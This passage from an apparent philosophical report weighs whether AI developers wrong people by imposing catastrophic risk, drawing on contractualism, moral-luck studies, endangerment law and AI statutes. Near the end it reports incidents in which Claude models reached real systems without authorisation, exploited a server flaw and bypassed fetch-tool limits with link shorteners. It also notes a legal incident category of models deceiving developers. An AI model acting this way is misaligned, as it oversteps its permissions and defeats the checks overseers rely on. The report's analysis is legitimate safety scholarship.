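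The losses start to outweigh the gains at a risk of about 13%. Using Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years instead of ten extra years raises this threshold to about 50%. Counting each year of the young woman's life double, on the ground that dying at 20 is worse than dying at 80, lowers the threshold from 13% to about 7%. Bostrom considers a related view, on which it matters most that people reach about 70, but rejects it because life after 70 might be excellent if medicine could restore people's health.

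A rule that favours the old also favours the 20-year-old if it still applies when she is old. Ambulances can be justified this way, since they endanger people when they speed through traffic, but nearly everyone may need one eventually. The same argument doesn't justify a launch that happens only once, because she would face the risk at 20 and would not get to benefit from another launch at 80.

At a 2% risk, counting expected years implies that the developer may launch, and that the 80-year-old could reasonably reject any rule that made it wait. But a sick person does not normally have a claim that others endanger healthy people to cure him. Suikkanen recounts a similar problem that Scanlon raised for the ex ante view. A rule that forced a few randomly chosen people into dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, but most people would still think it monstrous. A launch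 would similarly be a dangerous experiment, but on the entire population. The 13% is therefore better understood as the risk above which a launch wrongs the young woman than as a level of risk the developer is entitled to impose.

### A permission for every developer

Contractualists test general permissions, so a principle that lets one company take a risk also lets every company in the same position take it, as often as the position recurs. This matters for the *Faust parameter*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect people from other threats to their survival. Häggström does not give his own figure but says it is far below the current risk.

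He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude or Gemini. With independent risks, the chance of extinction after 35 releases is

1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 51%.

To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

The risks from different releases are probably not independent. If models are either all dangerous or all safe, depending on whether there is a flaw in the way companies train them, the total risk grows more slowly, and each harmless release is some evidence that the next will be harmless too. But later models are more capable, so past safety is limited evidence about them. Häggström's calculation is a good objection to judging each release separately, though it is too simple to use as a forecast.

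The same generality weakens the excuse that a company cannot slow down while its rivals race ahead. The principle should govern every company, and the people at risk have a strong reason to prefer a rule that all companies slow down to one that permits them to race, even though a single company may be unable to slow down alone. The employees' open letter of July 2026 asked for something close to such a rule. Without one, a company might still be able to justify carrying on if it showed the people exposed that stopping would leave everyone in greater danger. Pointing to competition is not enough to show this.

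So whether frontier AI development meets the contractualist standard depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the total risk is as high as Häggström believes, the launch in the example would wrong the 20-year-old unless success brought her far more than ten extra years. If it is a fraction of 1%, developers have a much better case, provided they take the precautions they can and the benefits reach the people they endanger.

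### Asking people first

Surgery also differs from AI development in who makes the decision. Bostrom imagines a patient choosing whether to have an operation. A surgeon who operated on a competent patient without asking would wrong him even if the operation was in his interest. One of the main complaints in Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström calls this omission a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset".

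Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models assume. He expects the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. But Bostrom himself observes that few people would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. One of his models allows for this caution, which makes the recommended waits somewhat longer.

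It is hard to say whose consent a developer would need. Häggström concedes that if every person had a veto, no project affecting large numbers of people could go ahead, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would stop. Yet the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has questioned whether an arrangement that individuals cannot opt out of deserves the name "informed consent". Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and in his reply to Bostrom he suggests that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

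Contractualism supports part of this demand. Kumar holds that whether an act is justifiable to someone does not depend on what she thinks of it, so it can be justifiable to her without her approval, or even if she refuses. But people generally have reason to want a say in whether somebody risks their lives. This gives them a strong objection to any principle that lets a few executives decide alone, particularly when a public decision would require little more from those executives than time. That objection does not depend on the size of the risk alone, and the developers have not answered it.

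A vote would not answer every complaint either. If a majority of older and sicker people chose to launch at a 20% risk, the 20-year-old could still say that the launch was worse for her than waiting would have been for any of them.

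## Whether harm that follows is a further wrong

Suppose a developer launches at a 20% risk, and the 20-year-old is right that this wrongs her. If the launch then kills her, it seems to wrong her again, or to wrong her much more seriously, as the mixed account implies. Anyone who holds the pure completed-wrong account must disagree. McCarthy, for example, would say that her death infringes no further right and only makes compensation due.

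### Two drunk drivers

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, describes two men, Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar on a snowy day and drive home drunk. Both skid. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced two and a half to 15 years in prison.

Philosophers call this problem *moral luck*. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made it famous in the 1970s. Most people find it plausible that we are responsible only for what we control, and Peter had no more control over his car than Hal had over his. Yet Peter seems to have done something worse.

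The puzzle is usually about blame, but we can also ask how much each man wronged the person he endangered. Suppose another child was playing a few feet from Hal's tree. On the harm-based account, Peter wronged the girl he killed, but Hal did not wrong this child. On the pure completed-wrong account, the two men wronged the two children equally. On the mixed account, both men wronged the children they endangered, but Peter wronged the girl more.

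The mixed account fits best with what the drivers should say to the two families. Hal should apologise to the parents of the child he nearly hit. If Peter told his victim's parents only that he was sorry for driving past their daughter in that state, he would leave out the most important thing, which is that he hit her.

A single act can infringe two claims of the same person, so Peter could have committed two wrongs even though he did only one thing. If a surgeon operates on a patient without his consent and carelessly cuts a nerve, the patient has two complaints against her.

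### Does the risk still matter after the harm?

The mixed account also implies that a victim still has a complaint about the risk after the harm has happened. Lazar (2017) defends this claim in *Risky Killing*, using two versions of a case in which Allie, a demolition worker, is about to blow up a building. In the first, somebody has checked the building, there is no sound from inside, and she puts the chance that anyone is there at 1%. In the second, she hears a voice that could be a television but probably isn't, and she puts the chance at 80%. In both, she goes ahead and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside through no fault of his own.

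Many philosophers would say that Allie is more to blame in the second version but that, given all the facts, she did the same thing to Bruce in both. Lazar thinks she wronged him more in the second.

One of his arguments concerns respect. Let *B* be the commercial value of demolishing the building and *V* the value of not killing an innocent person. If Allie goes ahead at an 80% risk, she acts as though

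*B* ≥ 0.8*V*,

so she treats an innocent life as worth at most 1.25 times the profit. At a 1% risk, she treats it as worth at most 100 times the profit. That may still be disrespectful, but it is much less so.

The other argument concerns security, which Lazar understands as avoiding wrongful harm reliably, not just by luck. Allie makes Bruce's safety depend more on luck in the second version, because she shows that she would go ahead at any risk up to 80%. If she had exposed another man, Charlie, to the same risk and he had survived, she would have damaged the security of both men but violated only Bruce's right to life. Lazar sees no reason why Bruce should lose the complaint he shares with Charlie just because he died.

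The argument from security is weaker than the argument from respect. It treats insecurity as an additional harm, so it faces Bowen's objection that this counts the same danger twice. The argument from respect avoids this objection. Bowen also objected that disrespect can't explain why people owe it to each other not to impose risks, but Lazar doesn't need disrespect to explain this, because Bruce already has a right not to be killed and the disrespect makes the violation of that right worse.

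Intentional killing is a harder case. If someone loads a revolver, spins the cylinder and shoots a man dead, the number of bullets he loaded may seem irrelevant, and Lazar notes that Derek Parfit thought it was. But Lazar thinks that if the gun had 1,000 chambers, the killer would wrong his victim more if he had loaded 999 of them than if he had loaded one. He suggests that we find this hard to see because the intention to kill is so bad that we overlook everything else. This is possible, but the dead man's family might reasonably think that the number of bullets is evidence about the killer and not about what he did to their relative.

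Lazar measures the risk by what Allie sincerely believed, provided she was sane. On his view, if she mistakes an obviously human cry for the call of a bushbaby, although she is in central London and nowhere near the zoo, her stupidity makes the wrong to Bruce less serious. Like any standard based on the agent's beliefs, this favours optimistic AI companies, which is a reason to measure the risk by the evidence instead.

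Lazar doesn't discuss AI, but we can extend his calculation to it. A developer who goes ahead with a launch that has a 2% risk of killing everyone acts as though avoiding the catastrophe were worth at most 50 times what the launch is worth. This may not be disrespectful if the launch would cure most diseases, but it is plainly insulting if the launch would mainly win the company customers from a rival.

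In one of Lazar's cases, Allie blows up a building. She thinks there is an 80% chance that someone is inside, but it is empty, and nobody had any prospect of being there. Lazar says she is to blame but has wronged nobody. It is unclear whether this also applies to a danger that never existed, such as the feared ignition of the atmosphere in 1945, because in that case there were people who would have been harmed if the danger had been real.

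### Blame and the limits of control

On Alexander and Ferzan's theory of culpability, Hal and Peter deserve the same punishment, because they made the same choice with the same beliefs and for the same reasons. The outcome of the skid depended on the ice and on where a child was standing.

This is a strong argument about blame. Someone who accepts it can also explain why people feel angrier with Peter. A death is upsetting, and a serious accident often means the driver was unusually reckless, though this one does not.

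But the argument doesn't show that the two men wronged the children equally. Lazar separates wronging from blame with a version of the demolition case in which somebody has secretly drugged Allie, making her reckless. She is probably blameless, but she still treats Bruce's life as nearly worthless and kills him. Williams makes a related point with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console the driver, but we would think it strange if he felt no worse than a passer-by.

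Alexander and Ferzan's argument works against the mixed account only if luck can't affect whether we wrong someone. This is less plausible than the claim about blame, because what we owe people often depends on luck. If a man posts the cash he owes and a thief steals the envelope, he isn't to blame, but his creditor is still unpaid. One could reply that the creditor is unpaid without being wronged. The mixed account doesn't depend on whether that reply succeeds, because Peter, unlike the debtor, was at fault. He chose to leave a child's life to luck, so it is odd for him to object that luck should not count against him.

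On a more modest alternative, the harm changes only what the wrongdoer owes afterwards. Peter would then have wronged the girl exactly as much as Hal wronged the other child, but would owe her family far more. This is close to McCarthy's view, and it fails for extinction just as his guarantee does. If an AI catastrophe left nobody to owe or be owed anything, the deaths would, on this view, add nothing to the wrong of having risked them. It is much easier to believe the mixed account, on which the developer would have wronged eight billion people by exposing them to the danger and wronged them again, far more seriously, by killing them.

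The mixed account also handles luck better than the harm-based account in the case of the two developers. The careless developer, who ignored a one-in-ten risk but caused no harm, has still wronged everyone. The careful developer, whose one-in-a-million risk led to disaster, may have infringed everyone's claims by killing them, but did not necessarily violate those claims if the risk was justified.

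### What people say about unlucky agents

Philosophers who write about moral luck often assume that ordinary people judge Peter more harshly than Hal. Psychologists have tested this assumption, and the results depend on what they ask and how they present the cases.

Cushman recruited volunteers through a website and used the answers of 160 people for each question. Everyone read eight short stories. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The stories varied in whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought the welding would burn it, and whether it did. Some participants rated how wrong her behaviour was on a seven-point scale, while others rated how permissible it was, how much blame she deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. The figures below are the percentages of variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

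| Judgement | What she believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Permissibility | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| Blame | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| Punishment | 38 | 30 | 20 |

The outcome hardly affected how wrong people judged the act to be, but it substantially affected blame and punishment. In a further experiment, Jenny's partner let go in time but was then burned by picking up a different piece of hot metal. People blamed agents who had failed to cause the harm *less* in such cases than when nobody got hurt. Cushman explains this by suggesting that we judge in two ways. We look at an act and ask what the person had in mind, and we look at a harm and ask who caused it. If something else caused the harm, the second way of judging tends to clear her.

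These stories are about people who do or don't expect to cause harm, not people who take a chance. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) uses cases closer to the two drivers. In each, a mother leaves her two-year-old son next to a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, and Beth finds hers standing where she left him.

When 196 Americans each read only one of the stories, they judged Anna more harshly, by 0.44 standard deviations for wrongness, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. When another 95 people read both stories and rated the two mothers side by side, the differences shrank to 0.16, 0.24 and 0.47. Of this second group, 89% gave the mothers the same rating for wrongness and 87% for blame, but only 64% did so for punishment.

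Kneer and Machery got similar results with a toymaker who uses a new supplier's paint without testing it for lead. Among 320 people who saw both outcomes, 89% gave the toymaker the same rating for wrongness in both cases and 83% did so for blame, but only 55% did so for punishment.

In Kneer and Machery's experiments, judgments of wrongness and blame shifted together, while judgments of punishment depended more on the outcome. In Cushman's experiments, blame had shifted with punishment instead. The wording may explain the difference, because Cushman asked how much "blame" someone deserved and Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" she was.

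Kneer and Machery also investigated why people are harsher when they see only the bad outcome. They asked a larger group, 566 people, how likely an accident had been. Those who read about the child who drowned put the chance at 59% on average, and those who read about the child who stayed safe put it at 47%, although the mothers had done the same thing. People seem to exaggerate a danger once they know it led to harm, and then conclude that the mother should have foreseen it. This hindsight bias accounted for much of the difference in how wrong they thought she was. For punishment, part of the effect remained after the researchers allowed for the bias.

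Later research mostly supports this. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers, and in one version a flood kills a worker and his two children. The outcome's effect on blame was 0.70 standard deviations among people who saw one version and 0.49 among those who saw both. For punishment, the effect fell from 1.18 to 0.63. The effects among people who saw both versions are still sizeable, so comparing the cases doesn't remove moral luck. More than 60% of people blamed the farmers equally, but only 49% would punish them equally. Nobes et al. (2023) used a story about a man who kills a suspected intruder, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. They too found that the outcome affected punishment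 directly, but affected blame and wrongness mainly by making the man seem more negligent.

These results count against the view that everyone sees Peter's act as more wrong than Hal's. They are less of a problem for the mixed account than they seem, because all three accounts are compatible with the two drives being equally impermissible. None of these experiments tested whether people thought the agent had wronged anyone in particular. A participant could answer that Anna and Beth behaved equally wrongly and still think Anna is far more accountable to her son. A better test would be to ask people whether Hal owes the child he missed an apology, and whether Peter owes his victim's parents a different one.

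Hindsight could also distort how people judge AI companies. If a risky model causes no catastrophe, people may decide that it was never very dangerous and that the company took reasonable care. A harmless release is some evidence of safety, but it doesn't change what the company knew when it released the model. Kneer and Skoczeń found that the most effective way to reduce hindsight bias was to have an expert tell people how likely the harm had been beforehand. For AI, someone would have to record such estimates before each release, and experts would disagree about them.

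### Endangerment and negligence

Under American criminal law, an act like Shooter's can be a crime even if it injures no one. The Model Penal Code, a template that has influenced many state laws, makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury. Courts are to presume both recklessness and danger if a person knowingly points a gun at someone, even if he thinks it isn't loaded.

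In the most extreme cases, New York punishes creating a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life by up to seven years in prison. The state's murder statute uses nearly the same words for one kind of murder but adds "and thereby causes the death of another person", and the maximum sentence rises to life. These laws roughly fit the mixed account, on which the offence is complete once the danger exists and a death turns it into a much graver one.

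In negligence law, by contrast, a person can win damages only by showing that the defendant owed her a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused her some damage. The child Hal missed therefore can't sue him for driving drunk, though the state can prosecute him. Michael Buckley, a railway worker, had no symptoms after his employer exposed him to asbestos for about an hour a day over some three years. In 1997 the US Supreme Court refused to let him recover damages for his fear of cancer, or a lump sum for the cost of future check-ups.

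Adar and Perry think the law should stop requiring damage for a negligence claim, partly because other parts of private law don't require it. A landowner can sue a trespasser who did no damage, and a person can sue someone who touched her without consent and left no mark. The absence of damage is a reason to refuse a claimant compensation, but not to deny that she has a claim, even though the usual reason for requiring damage is that there is otherwise nothing to compensate. A court could declare that the defendant had wronged her, award a token sum, or order him to stop, and an order to stop is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

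The main objection to the reform is that too many people could sue. A drunk driver may endanger hundreds of people on his way home, most of whom never notice him. In Buckley's case, the court observed that tens of millions of people might have been exposed to substances that would justify some kind of medical monitoring. If they could all sue, money and court time might go to healthy people while the sick waited. A defender can limit the reform to serious risks and to court orders that prevent harm, which cost less than damages. These limits answer much of the objection in the case of an employer with a few hundred workers.

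It helps less with AI, which neither the court nor the objection addressed. Eight billion people might have a claim against the same developer, and a judge who ordered the company to stop at one person's request would be deciding for all the others, including the dying 80-year-old who would rather it continued. That is a reason to leave the decision to a legislature or a regulator, but it doesn't show that the person who sued had no complaint.

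### What the AI laws penalise

Legislatures have begun to regulate the most capable AI models. The three main laws all allow a developer to be fined even if no catastrophe has occurred, but they differ in how close they come to penalising the danger itself.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they break the plan, fail to publish required documents, make a prohibited statement or fail to report a serious safety incident. These duties are mostly procedural, but harm matters indirectly because several of the incidents they must report involve death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

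New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists almost the same violations as California's law, and none of them requires that anyone has been hurt. Its penalty section, *Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amount depends on the "severity" of the violation, so a court might impose a larger fine if harm had followed, but the section doesn't require this.

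An earlier version of New York's AI safety bill came closer to outlawing the risk itself. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant roughly a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. According to Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), fines could reach $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the governor's final text reduced what developers had to do, after pressure from the technology industry. The penalty section now has no offence of creating an unreasonable risk.

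The closest substitute is a company's duty to follow its own plan. A company breaks the law if it releases a model more dangerous than its plan allows. But the company writes the plan, so it can narrow this duty by promising less.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks" to assess and mitigate those risks as well as document them. The European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks this duty up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if no harm results. Because the duty includes mitigation, a company that did all the paperwork but left a serious danger in place could be in breach, which brings the offence closer to reckless endangerment. The Act also bans some manipulative AI systems if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

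States can have good reason to penalise conduct that wrongs nobody, as with Thomson's ban on throwing logs onto the highway, so these laws are not evidence that risk alone wrongs people. A fine for publishing a safety plan late gives companies a reason to publish on time, whether or not the delay wrongs anyone.

The same caution applies to laws that do require harm. A legislature might punish careless drivers only when they hurt someone, because injuries are easy to prove, or it might bar people who were endangered but not hurt from suing, because trials are expensive. Neither choice implies that those people have no complaint.

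Rules about who may sue, like rules about what the state may punish, can have explanations unrelated to who was wronged. The New York act creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations, so only the attorney general can seek the penalty if a developer breaks its own safety plan. The explanations for that limit include court costs and the industry's influence on the bill.

Deterrence alone can explain why AI laws don't wait for harm. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid the largest disasters, where the damages could exceed that, and nobody could fine it after an extinction. So even a legislator who was sure that only actual harm wrongs people would have to penalise developers before anyone died.

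## Which wrong a bystander prevents at each stage

A legislature that penalises a developer early enough may stop it from putting anyone at risk. Few outsiders can do as much. Some can reduce a danger before people face it, and others can only protect people from a danger that already exists. The philosophers discussed so far do not work out which wrong an outsider prevents in each of these situations, so the analysis here is this report's own, built on their accounts.

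### Pills instead of bullets

In Roulette, the outcome follows the trigger-pull almost immediately, so nobody can help in between. In a slower version of the case, Shooter has six identical pills, two of which contain a poison that takes a day to work. She plans to pick one at random and dissolve it in the water that Target drinks at bedtime.

A visitor could take the pills away, so that Target faces no risk. She could talk Shooter into swapping one poisoned pill for a harmless one, which would cut the chance of death from one in three to one in six. Or she could arrive after Target has drunk the water and give Target an antidote, without knowing whether the water was poisoned.

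The three accounts disagree most about the antidote. On the harm-based account, Shooter will wrong Target only if Target dies, so the antidote may prevent the wrong. On the completed-wrong account, the visitor is too late to prevent the wrong, and saving Target's life doesn't undo it. On the mixed account, the antidote can still prevent the more serious of two wrongs. The harm-based account therefore gives a late rescuer a wrong to prevent, even though it gives people in danger little to complain about.

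On the harm-based account, swapping a pill halves the chance of a wrong. On the completed-wrong account, it may prevent no wrong at all, because Shooter can't justify exposing Target to a one in six chance of death either. The swap would make a difference to the wrong only if the smaller risk wronged Target less or were justified. An AI developer, unlike Shooter, might be able to justify some reduced level of risk.

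### The sum for one person

For each person exposed, let *p* be her chance of death if the bystander does nothing, and *q* her chance if the bystander helps. Her death counts for *h*. If the death also wrongs her, that adds *k*. If somebody wrongs her by exposing her to a risk of size *p*, that adds *w*(*p*), whatever happens later. The bystander's help is then worth the following.

| | Before anyone imposes the risk | Afterwards |
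|---|---|---|
| Natural danger | *h*(*p* − *q*) | *h*(*p* − *q*) |
| Harm-based | (*h* + *k*)(*p* − *q*) | (*h* + *k*)(*p* − *q*) |
| Completed-wrong | *h*(*p* − *q*) + *w*(*p*) − *w*(*q*) | *h*(*p* − *q*) |
| Mixed | (*h* + *k*)(*p* − *q*) + *w*(*p*) − *w*(*q*) | (*h* + *k*)(*p* − *q*) |

Nobody imposes a natural danger, so its two entries are the same. Stopping a risk altogether makes *q* zero. The same formulas cover limiting the damage, because a vaccine that would save half the victims of a disaster halves each person's chance of dying in it.

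Take the developer whose danger a bystander can reduce from 2% to 1%. Let *h* be 1 and *k* be 0.1, so that ten wrongful deaths count as much as eleven natural ones. Suppose imposing a risk above some permitted limit adds a fixed 0.005 for each person exposed, so that wronging 200 people counts as much as one natural death, and imposing a smaller risk adds nothing. The table gives the results for two possible limits, and for stopping the risk completely.

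| | Stop it (2% to 0) | Halve it beforehand, limit 1.5% | Halve it beforehand, limit 0.5% | Halve it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural danger | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Harm-based | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Completed-wrong | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Mixed | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The weights are arbitrary and only illustrate when each account adds a bonus. Whether a bystander should give *k* or *w* any weight is a separate question. On the harm-based account, the developer's danger gets the same 10% bonus at every stage. On the completed-wrong account, a bonus is possible only before the risk is imposed, and halving the risk qualifies for it only if the limit lies between 1% and 2%.

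If the limit is 1.5%, a bystander who cuts the risk from 2% to 1% prevents the developer from wronging people. If the limit is 0.5%, the developer wrongs everyone at either risk, so the bystander prevents no wrong, although the cut prevents 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. The bystander would also prevent no wrong if the limit were 3%, because neither risk would wrong anybody. Stopping the 2% risk entirely prevents a wrong under either limit in the table.

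The formulas count every death the developer causes as a wrong, even if the remaining risk is within the limit. Someone could reasonably disagree, because a death that results from a justified risk may infringe the victim's claim without violating it. On this view, *k* drops out once the risk falls below the limit. With a limit of 1.5%, halving the risk beforehand would then be worth 0.022 − 0.010 = 0.012 on the harm-based account and 0.017 on the mixed account. Bringing a risk within the limit matters more on this view, because any deaths that follow would no longer count as wrongs.

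### Does the wrong grow with the risk?

If the limit is sharp, a small reduction in risk that crosses it can matter more than seems plausible. Suppose the limit is 1.5%, and a bystander can reduce a developer's danger from 1.51% to 1.49%. This lowers each person's chance of death by only 0.0002, but it also prevents a wrong worth 0.005, for a total of 0.0052. Reducing an asteroid's danger by half a percentage point is worth 0.0050. So the bystander should reduce the developer's danger, although she could prevent 25 times as many deaths in expectation by working on the asteroid.

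We could avoid this by letting the wrong grow with the risk. If *w*(*p*) is half of *p*, reducing the danger from 2% to 1% beforehand is worth 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.015, and so is reducing it from 1% to zero. Every reduction prevents part of the wrong, whether or not it crosses a limit. This suits McCarthy's version of the right against risk, on which a larger risk is a larger burden. It fits less well with the idea that some risks, such as those from making toast, wrong nobody.

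With *w* in proportion to *p*, the completed-wrong account gives

(*h* + 0.5)(*p* − *q*)

beforehand, which has the same form as the harm-based account with *k* set at 0.5. Before anyone imposes the risk, a bystander could not tell the two accounts apart by what they recommend. They differ only afterwards, when the completed-wrong account drops the extra half. The formula also looks like the double counting that Bowen objected to. A defender can answer that the extra half is for how the developer treats people and not for a second harm, but it is suspicious that the insult should be exactly proportional to the danger.

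The wrong might instead grow faster than the risk. Suppose *w*(*p*) is 12.5 times the square of *p*, which gives 0.005 at 2% and 0.00125 at 1%. Reducing the risk from 2% to 1% is worth 0.01375, and reducing it from 1% to zero is worth 0.01125. If two developers impose these risks on the same people, and a bystander can take one percentage point off either, she should reduce the risk from the more reckless developer. This seems sensible, but a sharp limit doesn't reliably give the same result. With a limit of 0.5%, cutting the 2% risk to 1% prevents no wrong, while cutting the 1% risk to zero prevents that developer's wrong entirely.

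### Help that may not work

So far, we have assumed that the bystander always succeeds. If she has a 60% chance of success, and everyone finds out before the launch whether she succeeded, every figure falls to 60% of its size. The comparison with the natural danger does not change.

A failure that nobody notices is different. Suppose a researcher gives the developer a training method that has a 60% chance of reducing the risk to 1%, and no test can tell whether it worked. Given the evidence, the developer then imposes a risk of

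0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.4%

in either case. This is within a limit of 1.5%, so the researcher has prevented the wrong for certain, and on the completed-wrong account her help is worth 0.006 + 0.005 = 0.011. If the developer could check whether the method had worked, and would launch regardless, her help would be worth only 0.6 × 0.015 = 0.009. With a 40% chance of success, the order reverses. The risk is 1.6% if nobody can check, so she prevents no wrong and her help is worth 0.004, as against 0.006 if the developer can check.

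It is odd that a method should be worth more because nobody can test it. This result again comes from the sharp limit. If the wrong instead grows in proportion to the risk, the method with a 60% chance is worth 0.009 whether or not anyone can test it.

A bystander can also prevent the harm without telling anyone. If the visitor secretly replaces both poisoned pills with harmless ones, Target is safe. But Shooter still puts a pill in the glass believing, on good evidence, that there is a one in three chance it will kill Target. A completed-wrong account that measures risk by the evidence implies that Shooter wrongs Target as much as if the pills had not been replaced. To prevent that wrong, the visitor would have to take the pills away or tell Shooter about the swap.

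It follows that an outsider who secretly prepares defences against an AI disaster reduces the danger but doesn't make it less wrong for the developer to impose it, unless the developer knows or ought to know about the defences. Many people will disagree, because they will think the visitor has done everything that matters.

### When does a developer impose the risk?

On the completed-wrong and mixed accounts, the value of help depends on whether somebody has already imposed the risk, so it matters when the risk is imposed. Häggström asks whether Altman may *release* GPT-5, and release is a natural point to choose because it gives millions of people access to a model, but models have affected outsiders before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real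 systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four more kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it had disclosed in July and September. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports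 that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

None of this came close to a catastrophe. But the models acted on other people's systems while their developer was testing or using them internally, and a more dangerous model could do the same. Häggström's focus on release therefore seems too narrow.

Internal use might even be the main danger. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei thinks AI models may soon be able to build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. A company could lose control of that process without releasing a model.

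Training is harder to classify. A trained model can't do anything until someone runs it, so training may seem more like loading a revolver than firing it. Completing the training still creates some danger, even if the developer intends to keep the model locked away, because other people can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), just as they can steal a loaded revolver. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that securing the weights was one of Anthropic's main reasons for delaying the training of its next model.

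The developer seems to impose the risk in steps. Suppose that training adds 0.1 percentage points to each person's chance of death, internal use adds 0.5 and release adds 1.4, for a total of 2%. If a bystander finds a way to halve the risk from release after internal use has begun, the total falls to 1.3%.

If we judge each step separately against a limit of 1.5%, the developer never wronged anybody, because no single step exceeds the limit. This would let a developer impose almost any risk by dividing it into enough steps. People care about their total chance of dying, which is a good reason to judge the project as a whole. Judged that way, the developer would have crossed the limit at release, which the bystander can still prevent. Her help is worth 0.007 + 0.005 = 0.012 on the completed-wrong account.

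If the limit is 0.5%, the developer crossed it during internal use, when the total reached 0.6%. The bystander's help is then worth only 0.007. So on this account, the limit on the risk a developer may impose also sets a deadline for preventing the wrong, and a stricter limit means an earlier deadline.

### Buried waste and running systems

Some risky acts are over long before anyone is in danger, such as burying nuclear waste, a case Kumar discusses. Someone who reinforces the site 200 years later may save thousands of lives. But on the completed-wrong account, any wrong that the people who buried the waste did to later generations was complete when they buried it.

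On Kumar's view, a bystander could still prevent the wrong after the burial in one odd case. He thinks the burial wrongs nobody if the people it endangered never exist, so she could prevent the wrong by making sure those people are never born. Hardly anyone would call that help, which is a reason to doubt that a bystander should always want fewer wrongs, even when she also cares about deaths.

Publishing a model's weights is similar to burying the waste. Once people around the world have copied them, the developer can't take them back, and outsiders can only protect people from whatever follows. But a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so as long as it keeps a dangerous one running, it goes on exposing people to danger.

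Suppose such a system adds 0.2 percentage points to everyone's risk each month, and the developer plans to run it for ten months. If a bystander gets it shut down after six months, the added risk totals 1.2 points, which is below a limit of 1.5. If she gets it shut down after nine months, the total is 1.8 points and the wrong is already complete. On the completed-wrong account, she then gets credit only for preventing the remaining 0.2 points of risk.

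That seems too little. If a man has kept someone locked in a cellar for nine months, freeing her before the tenth prevents him from wronging her further, even though he has already wronged her. Continuing to expose people to a serious danger looks similar. This is another reason to think that the wrong grows as the danger accumulates, with each month above the limit adding to it. A defender of the completed-wrong account can accept this, because even if a wrong is complete as soon as someone imposes a risk, she can still impose more risk the next day.

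A developer that brings out a series of models repeats the imposition, even if it never runs any of them for long. Help that comes too late for one model can then be in time for the next. Suppose a safety method reduces the risk from each of the next ten models from 2% to 1%, and the risks are independent. Each person's chance of dying falls from

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18.3% to 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

With a limit of 1.5% for each model, the method also prevents up to ten wrongs to each person. Preventing these wrongs adds a total value of about 0.046 to the 0.087 from the reduction in deaths, after allowing for the chance that an earlier catastrophe ends the series.

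Häggström's objection to judging each release separately suggests that the 1.5% limit should apply to the whole series instead. If it does, two models at 1% each exceed it. The method still saves as many lives in expectation, but it only delays when the developer crosses the limit, from the first model to the second.

### Blocking a model or waiting

The sums hold only if somebody can change the size of the danger. Amodei (2026) makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He proposes legislation for the most advanced AI but opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

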